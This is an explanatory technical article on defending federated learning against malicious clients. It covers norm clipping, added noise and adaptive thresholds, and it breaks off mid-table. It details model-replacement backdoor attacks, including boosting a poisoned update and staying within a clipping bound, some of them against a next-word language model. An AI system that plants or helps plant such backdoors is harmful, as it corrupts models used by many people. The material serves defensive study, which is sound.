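# Norm clipping and added noise as defenses against malicious clients in federated learning

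## How federated averaging works and how one malicious client can overwrite the model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organizations, without collecting the data in one place. A central server sends the current model to participants, called clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the resulting change, and the server averages these changes into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), Google uses federated learning extensively in its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple has used it for its QuickType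 keyboard and the voice classifier behind "Hey Siri".

Clients keep their data private, so the server cannot see their examples or check how they trained. A client controlled by an attacker can therefore return any update the attacker chooses. The defense in use that takes the least computation limits the length of every client's update and often adds random noise to the average. Defenders have reason to start with length because of how averaging works.

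### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which one can treat as a single vector $w$. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the model $w_t$ and picks a random set of clients $S_t$; with phones, it usually considers only devices that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each chosen client downloads $w_t$ and runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on its own data. That is, it takes a small batch of examples, computes how the parameters should shift to reduce the model's error on them, makes a small shift in that direction, and repeats, often passing over all its data several times. Then it subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with. The difference is the client's update, $\Delta_k$ for client $k$, a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters. The server combines the updates:

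$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, so clients with more data count for more, and $\eta$ is the server learning rate, a multiplier chosen by the system's operator. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) write the round this way in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' locally trained models, as in the original algorithm.

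Clients do so much work between rounds because communication is the bottleneck. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient at a time. Averaging separately trained neural networks usually does not produce a good network. When they averaged two digit recognizers that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad. When both started from the same parameters and then trained on separate samples of 600 images, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this effect, since all clients in a round start from the same $w_t$.

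Federated averaging runs in two different settings. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of one million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part once or never. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organizations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100 of them, nearly always online and able to join every round. An attacker with a single client can therefore attack repeatedly in a cross-silo system but may get only one chance in a cross-device system. The model-replacement attack described below is the main reason to doubt Avent and colleagues' suggestion that a lone client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting.

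### What attackers want and what they control

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy or makes the model useless. A backdoor attack, also called a targeted attack, makes the model wrong on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves it accurate elsewhere. The attack success rate, or backdoor accuracy, is the share of those inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. A successful backdoor barely changes main-task accuracy, so an operator who watches only that number has little reason to suspect an attack.

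Some backdoors depend on a mark that the attacker adds to the input, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of an image. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a paper on defenses, defines federated backdoors in terms of such hidden triggers. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "semantic backdoors" for those that work on unmodified inputs, which users can set off without knowing the backdoor exists. For example, an image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, or a phone keyboard might complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" to benefit a restaurateur.

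Attackers also differ in how much of a client they control. In data poisoning, they can corrupt only the training examples, for instance by changing labels, and the client's software then trains on them as normal. In model poisoning, they write the update themselves. Poisoned data affects the server only through the client's update, so model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. They also pointed out that an attacker may be able to poison the data of far more clients than they can fully take over, so data poisoning is not always the smaller threat.

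### The model-replacement attack

Suppose 30 clients with equal numbers of examples take part in a round, and the server learning rate is 1. An attacker controls one client and has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ on a mixture of correct and mislabeled examples. The attacker wants the server to adopt $w^*$. Let $v = w^* - w_t$ be the step from the current model to the backdoored one, and let its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) be 1.

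If the attacker submits $v$ as an ordinary client would, the server divides it by 30 along with everything else. The model moves about 0.033 toward $w^*$, and the honest updates of this round and later ones soon wash the change out. So the attacker submits $30v$ instead:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{30}\Big(30v + \sum_{k \neq 1}\Delta_k\Big) = w^* + \frac{1}{30}\sum_{k \neq 1}\Delta_k$$

The new model is the attacker's model plus one thirtieth of the sum of the 29 honest updates. Late in training, honest updates shrink, and they largely cancel one another because the clients have different data. The added term is therefore small, and one client has replaced the shared model in a single round.

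The general multiplier, or boost factor, is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}{\eta\, n_1}$$

where $n_1$ is the attacker's number of examples. It grows with the number of clients in the round, and it grows when the server learning rate falls. It shrinks when the attacker's weight rises, and here the basic scheme has a soft spot, since the clients themselves report how many examples they hold. An attacker who claims as many examples as the other 29 clients together has half the total weight and needs a boost of only 2. A limit on length therefore does little unless the server also caps the weights or gives every client the same one.

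Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on image classification and next-word prediction. The image task used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The prediction task used the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The boost factor was about 100 in both. Their formula divides by the total number of clients rather than the number in each round, so in the notation used above, the image experiment had a server learning rate of 0.1 and a boost factor of $10/0.1 = 100$.

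A single malicious client, chosen in a single round, immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually as honest clients kept training. Even a weak backdoor, whose trigger sentence was common in ordinary posts, stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Data poisoning by one client in one round had no effect. When attackers took part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the clients in the image task matched data poisoning with 20%. In the word task, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed 400 clients to match this according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000, according to its results section. That is 50 or 250 times as many.

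Backdoors planted near convergence also lasted much longer than those planted in the earliest rounds, which disappeared quickly because the honest updates were still large and pointed in the same direction. An attacker cannot choose when the server will select their client, but many deployed systems keep training after the model has converged, which gives the attacker more chances to plant a lasting backdoor.

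This attack works because the attacker's update is long, with a norm of 30 in the example. Sun and colleagues trained a digit recognizer with 30 clients per round and found that in most rounds 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues got high backdoor accuracy with multipliers well below 100, and the length they needed depended on the backdoor. With a multiplier of 80, the update that taught the keyboard model "pasta from Astoria is palatable" had a norm of 89.5, while the one for "pasta from Astoria tastes delicious" had a norm of 26.7, since a rare phrase with a common ending needs a smaller update. An attacker who controls five clients in the same round of 30 can also send shorter updates, since each client needs to send only $6v$. Still, a lone attacker with only one round needs an update much longer than the honest ones, and a limit on length prevents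 this.

### Why the server may not see the attack

The server could easily spot one update of norm 30 among 29 short ones if it could inspect each client's update. Often it cannot, because individual updates leak private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a language model in which certain parameters change only if the user has typed a certain word, so the nonzero entries of an update reveal which words the user recently typed.

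Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing more about any single one. In its simplest form, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts, with all sums taken modulo some fixed number. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 9, and the modulus is 100. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 40, clients 1 and 3 on 70, and clients 2 and 3 on 20. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds and the other subtracts, so they submit 13, 85 and 19. None of these numbers alone reveals anything about the value behind it, but they add up to 117, which is 17 modulo 100, the correct total. The working protocol applies this to whole vectors. It also tolerates up to a third of the phones dropping out midway, which would otherwise leave some random numbers uncancelled and make the sum wrong.

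With secure aggregation, the server cannot tell whether the sum includes a malicious update, or who sent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that this makes their attack easier. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a quantum version of secure aggregation, also lists the server's reduced ability to detect misbehaving clients among the drawbacks. The server also cannot shorten an update it never sees, so someone else has to enforce the limit. Giving up secure aggregation would solve the problem but lose the privacy that led people to federated learning.

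### Differential privacy and the defense

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the finished model can still reveal something about one client's data. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied it to federated averaging with the whole client as the unit of protection. Call two datasets neighbors if one of them is the other plus all the examples of a single client. A randomized training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbors $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

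$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon limits how much one client's presence or absence can change the probability of any outcome, and delta is a small allowance for exceptions. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one client can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, delta aside. The next-word model in the 2017 paper had $\varepsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, which permits a factor of about 100. Differential privacy doesn't assume that clients are honest, so a procedure that satisfies it for any update a client might send also limits what a malicious client can do to the model.

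If an update's norm exceeds a fixed threshold, the server scales the update down so that its norm equals the threshold. It then averages the updates as before and can add Gaussian noise to the average. Differentially private training uses the same steps, but Sun and colleagues added much less noise than a useful privacy guarantee would need, only enough to hinder attacks, and called the combination weak differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried clipping and noise against their own attack, with partial success and a loss of main-task accuracy. In the example of 30 equal clients, a threshold of 3 means that the attacker who wanted to move the model by 1 can move it by at most 0.1 in a round.

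## Clipping each client's update

For a threshold $C$, $n$ equally weighted clients in a round and a server learning rate of $\eta$, the clipping rule and the averaging step are

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k, C) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k, C)$$

With a threshold of 3, an update of norm 2 passes unchanged, while an update of norm 30 has every entry multiplied by 0.1, which shortens it without changing its direction. Clipping has to come before averaging because if the server averaged first and then shortened the average, the attacker's update of norm 30 would still outweigh the 29 honest ones and determine the direction of the step.

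The server could also reject any update longer than the threshold. Sun and colleagues begin with this rule but treat it as equivalent to clipping, because they assume that the attacker knows the threshold and never exceeds it, which gives the attacker the same influence under either rule. The rules affect honest clients differently, however. In Sun and colleagues' digit task, a threshold of 2 would reject up to a tenth of honest updates in most rounds, possibly from the clients with the most unusual data, while clipping would shorten those updates and keep them. The two rules can also be combined, as in the secure system that Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) describe in *RoFL*, where honest clients clip their own updates and the server discards any update that fails a length check.

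Sun and colleagues' clipping formula sums the clients' updates without dividing by the number of clients, but their arithmetic implies an average. With 30 clients and a server learning rate of 1, they convert thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 into 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33, which are the thresholds divided by 30. Under a plain sum, one client could move the model by the full threshold.

### How far malicious clients can move the model

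Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious, and call that group $B$. The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms, and no clipped update has a norm above $C$, so

$$\left\lVert \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k \in B} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k, C) \right\rVert \le \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k \in B} \lVert \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k, C) \rVert \le \frac{\eta\, m\, C}{n}$$

The malicious clients reach this limit if they all send updates of norm $C$ in the same direction. The limit holds whatever they send and whatever data the clients have. With $n = 30$, $C = 3$, $\eta = 1$ and one malicious client, the limit is 0.1, as in the earlier example.

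The limits add up over many rounds. An attacker who participates in every round can push the model by up to 1 in 10 rounds and up to 100 in 1,000 rounds. An attacker who participates in one round out of 200 does so only five times in 1,000 rounds, which limits the total push to 0.5, and needs about 2,000 rounds to push the model by 1.

If a fraction $p$ of all clients is malicious, one of them is selected on average every $1/(pn)$ rounds, and Sun and colleagues use this relation to set the attack frequency in their experiments. With $n = 30$ clients per round, one malicious client in every round corresponds to 3.3% of all clients, and one in every 200 rounds to about 0.017%, or some 1,700 phones out of ten million. The actual number per round varies because clients are selected at random. At 3.3%, roughly 36% of rounds contain no malicious client and 26% contain two or more. The average limit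 on the total push over $T$ rounds is $\eta\,p\,C\,T$, which does not depend on $n$ because selecting more clients per round dilutes each malicious update but also includes proportionally more of them.

These totals include only the malicious updates. Honest clients train from the shifted model, and their next updates can pull it back or, if their data are unrelated to the backdoor, leave the shift in place. So the totals do not limit how far the attacked model can end up from the model that training without an attacker would have produced.

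### What the bound leaves open

Clipping limits the size of an update, but the attacker still chooses its direction. Sun and colleagues built an attack that keeps the update within the clipping limit $C$. The malicious client trains on the backdoor, repeatedly shortening its change to the model to a norm of at most $C/\beta$, and then multiplies the result by the boost factor $\beta$. In the running example, the client trains a change of norm at most 0.1 and multiplies it by 30, so the update has norm at most 3 and clipping leaves it unchanged.

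Clipping also does not stop an attacker who takes part in many rounds, unless honest clients' updates undo the damage. Lycklama and colleagues put one malicious client into every round of a 30-client digit task and set the threshold at 1.5 times the median norm. When the attacker wanted the model to read ordinary 7s as 1s, backdoor accuracy stayed below 10%, since many honest clients have ordinary 7s and their updates kept undoing the change. When the target was the European style of 7, which is rare in the data, backdoor accuracy reached 50% after 75 rounds. In both cases, clipping stopped an attacker who took part in only one round.

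The limit also grows in proportion to the number of colluding clients. In the same digit task, with ordinary 7s as the target, the attack almost never succeeded when up to 2 of the 30 clients were malicious, but it succeeded more than half the time when 8 were. The malicious clients divided the update among themselves, so each needed less boosting.

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved a limit on every method whose result would be the same if clients swapped updates with one another in any round, which includes the clipping rule above. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for participants who may send anything.) For any such method, there is a simple training problem on which repeated attacks keep the model away from the best solution, however long training runs. The attackers hide a small, constant push within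 the ordinary variation among honest updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose momentum as a remedy, with each client sending a running average of its own gradients. Averaging over many rounds cancels out random variation, which makes a constant push from an attacker visible. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), this has become the leading approach. However, it needs the same clients to return round after round, so it suits a group of hospitals much better than phones that take part once. The theory also assumes that the set of attackers never changes.

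### Variants of the rule

The server could instead have each client send its whole trained model and clip the norm of that. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* that this can keep training from ever reaching the right answer. Suppose a model has one parameter, three clients prefer −0.5, −0.5 and 10, and the best compromise is their average, 3. If the clipping threshold is 1, the average of the clipped models can never exceed 1. Clipping updates does not impose this limit, because the model can still move any distance over many rounds. Updates also usually have much smaller norms than models, so the threshold can be smaller.

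**One threshold or one per layer.** Because the update to one layer of a neural network may be far longer than the update to another, McMahan and colleagues, in their work on private language models, compared a single threshold $S$ for the whole update with a separate threshold $S_j$ for each layer. They chose the separate thresholds so that $S = \sqrt{\sum_j S_j^2}$, which limits the whole update to a norm of $S$ either way and so gives the same influence bound. The simplest choice for $L$ layers is $S_j = S/\sqrt{L}$. With four layers and $S = 3$, each layer may have a norm of up to 1.5. A backdoor that sits almost entirely in one layer can then have a norm of up to 3 under a single threshold but only about 1.5 under separate ones. However, clipping by layer also changes the direction of an honest update whose length is concentrated in one layer.

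**Which norm.** The norm used so far is known as L2. The system of Lycklama and colleagues can instead limit the largest single entry, known as the $L_\infty$ norm. For an update with $d$ entries,

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_\infty$$

In a model with a million parameters, a limit of 0.003 on every entry guarantees an L2 norm of at most 3, but an L2 limit of 3 still allows an update that changes a single parameter by 3. The limit on entries is therefore stricter here, and it also clips honest updates that change a few parameters a lot.

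The bound on each client's influence assumes equal weights. If the server instead weights clients by the number of examples they report, an attacker can exceed the bound by overstating its number. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the server has no effective way to check these reports. Suppose 29 honest clients have 100 examples each and the attacker claims 10,000. The attacker then has 10,000/12,900, or 78%, of the total weight, and its update, clipped to norm 3, moves the model by 2.3 instead of the 0.1 it would under equal weights.

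Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2021), in *Towards Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, note that earlier defenses either ignored unequal data sizes or assumed that the server already knew the weights, and they propose truncating the weights. McMahan and colleagues also cap them, giving client $k$ the weight $\min(n_k/\hat{w}, 1)$, so examples beyond $\hat{w}$ add no weight. With $\hat{w} = 100$, the attacker who claims 10,000 examples is back to 0.1.

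McMahan and colleagues clip each update before weighting it, but they remark that only the weighted update needs a limited norm. A server could therefore clip $n_k\Delta_k$ instead, and a client that exaggerated $n_k$ could not push its weighted update past the limit. The exaggeration would still shrink the other clients' contributions if the server divided by the sum of the reported counts. In the example, the false claim raises this sum from 3,000 to 12,900 and shrinks every honest contribution to less than a quarter of its proper size. Dividing by a fixed number prevents this, and one of the two estimators of McMahan and colleagues divides by the total weight expected in a round.

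### Clipping around a reference vector

The rule so far measures an update's length from zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed measuring it from a reference vector $v$, by default the previous round's average. This is centered clipping:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k - v,\, C)$$

Clipping each update's difference from a reference vector $v$, instead of the update itself, helps when honest updates are similar. Suppose they all have a norm of about 2 but lie within 0.5 of $v$. Clipping around zero needs a threshold of 2 to leave them intact, so one attacker among 30 clients can move the average by up to 0.067. Clipping around $v$ needs a threshold of only 0.5, which lowers that limit to 0.017. The gain is small when honest updates mostly cancel one another, as they do late in training, because their average is then close to zero. A single pass needs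 only the sum of the clipped differences, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

The proof behind centered clipping requires that at most 10% of the clients are malicious and that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, which federated clients rarely do. Its error bound is also loose. With 10% malicious clients, it allows a squared error as large as $400\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the typical squared distance between two honest updates, though Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve the constant. In their experiments, mostly with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, training on CIFAR-10, centered clipping with momentum was more accurate than the median and the other robust averages in almost every case.

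*Byzantines can also Learn from History: Fall of Centered Clipping in Federated Learning* (2022) disputes that centered clipping is robust. One weakness follows from the formula, since anyone who receives two successive models can subtract them to work out the reference vector, and so knows exactly where the clipping boundary lies.

### How clipping biases honest training

If every honest update had the same norm, clipping would only shrink their average, much like lowering the server learning rate. When the norms differ, clipping shrinks some updates more than others. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) explains that this can change the direction of the average because clients clip without knowing the overall gradient.

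Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Clip21*, show how bad this can get with just two clients. Take a model with one parameter $x$. The first client's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is $4.5x^2$, and the second client's is $-0.5x^2$. The average loss is $2x^2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. Training starts at $x = 2$, and each client sends the negative of its gradient as its update:

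- The first client sends −18 and the second sends +2. Their average is −8, which points toward 0 as it should.
- With a threshold of 1, the updates become −1 and +1. Their average is 0.

The model stays at 2 forever, and it would also stay at any other starting point of 1 or more. Making the first client's loss steeper can raise the average loss where the model is stuck without limit, and it still does not move.

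Zhang and colleagues give a three-client example in which clipping can hurt or help. The clients' losses are $\frac{1}{2}(x-4)^2$, $\frac{1}{2}(2x-1)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(6x+1)^2$, and the average loss is again lowest at $x = 0$. If each client takes one gradient step per round, training settles at 0 without clipping and at 0.5 with a clipping threshold of 1. Clipping makes the three updates nearly equal in size, so the two clients that mildly prefer a higher value outweigh the one that strongly prefers a lower value. If each client instead trains until it reaches its own optimum, plain averaging is already biased and settles at 1.44, and clipping reduces this to 0.67.

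Zhang and colleagues also measured the bias without added noise, using a threshold of half the average update norm. On CIFAR-10, clipping lowered the accuracy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, by 4.8 percentage points when clients had similar data and 7.3 points when their data differed. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a newer design, by 0.5 and 1.6 points. ResNet-18's updates had more similar norms, which fits the explanation above. In their analysis, the part of the bias from unequal norms across clients is unavoidable, because it remains even if every client computes its update from all of its data.

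A higher threshold reduces the bias but lets attackers influence the model more. Das, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives*, instead scale every update, including short ones, to exactly the threshold. This limits each client's influence as much as clipping does and makes short honest updates larger relative to the added noise. With noise for a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$, it improved accuracy over clipping by 1.5 to 2.8 points on three image datasets. It does not fix the two-client standstill, because the two updates would still have length 1 and point in opposite directions.

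Khirirat and colleagues avoid the harm that clipping does to convergence by having each client send in later rounds whatever clipping removes. Each client keeps its own reference vector, sends only the clipped difference between its gradient and that vector, and adds what it sent to the vector. They prove that training converges about as fast as it would without clipping, but they assume that all clients are honest. The method gives up clipping's protection against malicious clients because in every round the server applies the running total of what each client has sent. A malicious client with a threshold of 3 among 30 clients can therefore push the model by 0.1 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 1.0 in the tenth. After ten rounds the pushes add up to 5.5, compared with 1 under ordinary clipping.

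## Choosing the clipping threshold

A lower threshold limits attackers' influence more but also distorts honest training more. When the server adds noise for differential privacy, a low threshold has the further advantage of requiring less noise, since the noise must grow in proportion to the threshold.

No single threshold suits every system, because the norm of honest updates depends on the model, the amount of data per client, the client learning rate and other settings. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) found update norms from 0.22 to 135 across six standard federated learning tasks. A threshold of 3 would leave at least 90% of updates unchanged throughout training for image classification on CIFAR-100, but would shorten at least 90% of updates for a simple classifier of Stack Overflow posts.

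### Fixed thresholds

Sun and colleagues tested fixed thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 against their attack that stays within the threshold. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and treated each of 3,383 writers as a client with about 100 images. In each round, 30 clients trained a small image classifier for five passes over their own data. One of the 30 was malicious in every round and tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labeled examples of the same 7s.

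With a threshold of 3, the attack failed and main-task accuracy hardly changed. A threshold of 5 did not stop the attack unless the server also added noise. A threshold of 3 suited this task because, in most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates already had norms below 3.

This result is hard to apply to other systems. The test covered one dataset, one network and one way of building the malicious update, and Sun and colleagues give no method for finding the threshold. With a threshold of 10, they also found that the attack became harder as the number of writers whose 7s it targeted rose from 10 to 50, so a threshold that stops one backdoor may let an easier one through.

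Lycklama and colleagues used the same kind of digit data with a different network, again with one attacker in every round. A threshold of 1 stopped the backdoor on ordinary 7s with hardly any loss of accuracy. A threshold of 10 was too loose, and 0.1 shortened honest clients' updates so much that training slowed down. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 5 worked, 30 was too loose and 1 was too tight.

The effect of the clipping threshold also depends on the server learning rate $\eta$. Clipping shrinks the average update, so operators often raise $\eta$ to compensate, and Andrew and colleagues searched over rates up to ten times the original for this reason. With 30 clients, one attacker can move the global model by at most 0.1 under either $C = 1$ and $\eta = 3$ or $C = 3$ and $\eta = 1$. The lower threshold still reduces the attacker's influence relative to honest clients. If honest updates have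 a norm of 2, an attacker's update can be 1.5 times as long as an honest one under a threshold of 3, but no longer than the clipped honest ones under a threshold of 1.

### Why a fixed threshold loosens over time

Honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges, because there is less left to correct. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2021), which proposes a defense against backdoors, reports this pattern on three datasets. If honest updates have a norm of 2 early in training and 0.5 late in training, a fixed threshold of 3 allows an attacker's update to be 1.5 times as long as an honest one at the start and 6 times as long at the end. The threshold is therefore loosest relative to honest updates in the late rounds, when a planted backdoor also lasts longest.

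The size of this effect varies by task. When Lycklama and colleagues set the threshold to 1.5 times the median norm in each round, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digit task and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. A server that fixed it at the highest value would have had a threshold up to 3.6 times too high on the digit task, but only up to 1.4 times too high on CIFAR-10.

An operator could lower the threshold by hand during training. McMahan and colleagues did this with a language model and got better accuracy than with a constant threshold. But Andrew and colleagues point out that a good schedule of thresholds is even harder to find in advance than a single good value.

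### Clipping to a multiple of the median

Instead, the server can compute a new threshold in each round from the norms of that round's updates:

$$C_t = r \cdot \mathrm{median}\big(\lVert\Delta_1\rVert, \dots, \lVert\Delta_n\rVert\big)$$

The mean norm would be an unsafe basis for the threshold because a single attacker can inflate it. Among 30 clients, one malicious update of norm 3,000 raises the mean by about 100, but it moves the median no further than any other update in the upper half would.

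Lycklama and colleagues set the multiplier $r$ to 1.5, which did not slow training in their tests. They advise against $r = 1$ because discarding every update above the median would remove half of them. Nguyen and colleagues use $r = 1$, but they shorten the long updates instead of discarding them. The multiplier still needs tuning, though Lycklama and colleagues expect it to depend less on the network's design than a fixed threshold does.

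In the system of Nguyen and colleagues, the server filters the updates before clipping them. It compares their directions, keeps a cluster containing more than half of them and rejects the outliers. It then clips the remaining updates to the median norm, averages them with equal weights and adds noise in proportion to the threshold. The server computes the median over all updates, including the rejected ones, which protects the threshold against mistakes by the filter. Suppose 12 of 30 clients are malicious and the filter wrongly keeps all 12 along with only 4 honest clients. The attackers would control the median of these 16 norms, but not the median of all 30, because they are a minority of the clients.

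Nguyen and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, so attackers cannot move the median outside the range of honest norms. That range can be wide, but the following calculation, which does not come from either paper, gives a tighter limit.

Let $a$ be the malicious share of the clients in a round. If all malicious clients send very long updates, every update below the median norm is honest. These updates make up half of all updates, and honest clients send a share $1-a$ of the total, so the median is the $0.5/(1-a)$ quantile of the honest norms. If all malicious clients send very short updates, the honest updates below the median make up only $0.5-a$ of the total, so the median is the $(0.5-a)/(1-a)$ quantile. With $a = 0.2$, the median therefore stays between the 37.5th percentile ($0.3/0.8$) and the 62.5th percentile ($0.5/0.8$) of the honest norms, whatever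 the attackers send.

If the server clips to the median norm and honest norms are spread evenly between 1 and 2, malicious clients making up 20% of the total can raise the threshold from 1.5 to about 1.63 or lower it to about 1.38. Raising it gives each attacker about 8% more influence, and lowering it makes the server clip more honest updates. With 40% malicious clients, attackers can move the threshold anywhere between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the honest norms, and with 49%, between the 2nd and 98th.

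The share $a$ is for a single round, and it varies because clients are selected at random. If 20% of all clients are malicious and each round selects 30 clients, at least 15 of them are malicious in about one round in 4,300. In such a round the attackers can raise the threshold as far as they like and replace the model. A fixed upper limit on the threshold prevents this.

With secure aggregation, the server cannot compute the norms of clients' updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest having clients report them and consider the loss of privacy small. The server does not need to verify the reports, because a false norm affects the median no more than a malicious update with that norm would. It still needs to check that each update's norm is within the resulting threshold.

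Two proposals from 2026 also set thresholds from medians, but to improve accuracy under privacy noise rather than to stop attackers. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the server uses the median norm of one round's updates as the threshold for the next, subject to a minimum. Clients clip their gradients to this threshold during local training, before adding noise. A malicious client can skip the clipping, since the server does not clip the updates it receives. The current threshold also affects the next one, because clients train with clipped gradients. If a server instead clipped whole updates and set the next threshold to the median of the clipped norms, the threshold could never rise, because that median cannot exceed the current threshold.

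*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) describes a method in which each client sets its own threshold for each layer, using the median gradient norm of its training examples. This cut the test error from 0.0055 with a fixed threshold to 0.00007, but on a tiny artificial task, predicting $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ from $x_1$ and $x_2$. The method assumes that clients follow the protocol, so it offers no protection against a malicious client, which can choose whatever threshold it wants.

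### Tracking a quantile with one bit per client

Andrew and colleagues estimate the median, or any other quantile, without collecting the norms. Each client compares the norm of its update with the current threshold $C$ before clipping. It sends 1 if the norm is at most $C$ and 0 if it is larger, along with its clipped update. The server computes the share $b$ of clients that sent 1 and compares it with a target $\gamma$, which is 0.5 for the median:

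$$C \leftarrow C \cdot e^{-\eta_C (b - \gamma)}$$

The rate $\eta_C$ controls how fast the threshold moves, and Andrew and colleagues use 0.2. Suppose the threshold is 3, the target is 0.5 and 80% of the clients report updates below the threshold. The server multiplies the threshold by $e^{-0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.94$, which lowers it to 2.83. If only 30% reported updates below it, the threshold would rise to 3.12. It stops moving when half of the updates lie below it.

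This rule comes from a standard way to find a quantile by gradient descent. For a norm $X$, define a loss of $(1-\gamma)(C - X)$ if $X \le C$ and $\gamma(X - C)$ otherwise. Its slope with respect to $C$ is $1-\gamma$ in the first case and $-\gamma$ in the second, so its average slope over the clients is $b - \gamma$, which is zero when $C$ is at the target quantile. Ordinary gradient descent would subtract $\eta_C(b - \gamma)$ from $C$. With a rate of 0.2 and a target of 0.5, that changes the threshold by at most 0.1 per round, which is very slow if honest norms are around 100 and could make the threshold negative if they are around 0.01. The rule avoids both problems by multiplying $C$ by a factor instead of subtracting from it.

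Andrew and colleagues start the threshold at 0.1, below the norms they expect. If every update is longer than the threshold, the threshold grows by about 10% per round and reaches ten times its starting value in about 25 rounds. Starting too high is riskier in private training, because the noise is proportional to the threshold and a lot of early noise can ruin the model.

The share $b$ reveals a little about the clients' updates, so the server also adds noise to the count of 1s. With 100 clients per round, Andrew and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of 5, which keeps the error in $b$ below 0.1 in 95% of rounds. In their example, the noise on the updates has to be only 0.5% larger to keep the same overall privacy guarantee.

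The experiments compared this method with fixed thresholds on all six tasks, with 100 clients per round. Each task was tested with five fixed thresholds spread over the range of norms seen during training, and the best one was picked afterwards. Each task used the most noise that reduced its performance by no more than 5%, and the server learning rate was retuned for each setting.

| Task | Range of honest norms | Best fixed threshold | Score with best fixed threshold | Score with median |
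|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.75–2.2 | 0.98 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| EMNIST character recognition | 0.28–0.85 | 0.37 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| EMNIST autoencoder (lower is better) | 0.22–0.95 | 0.32 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
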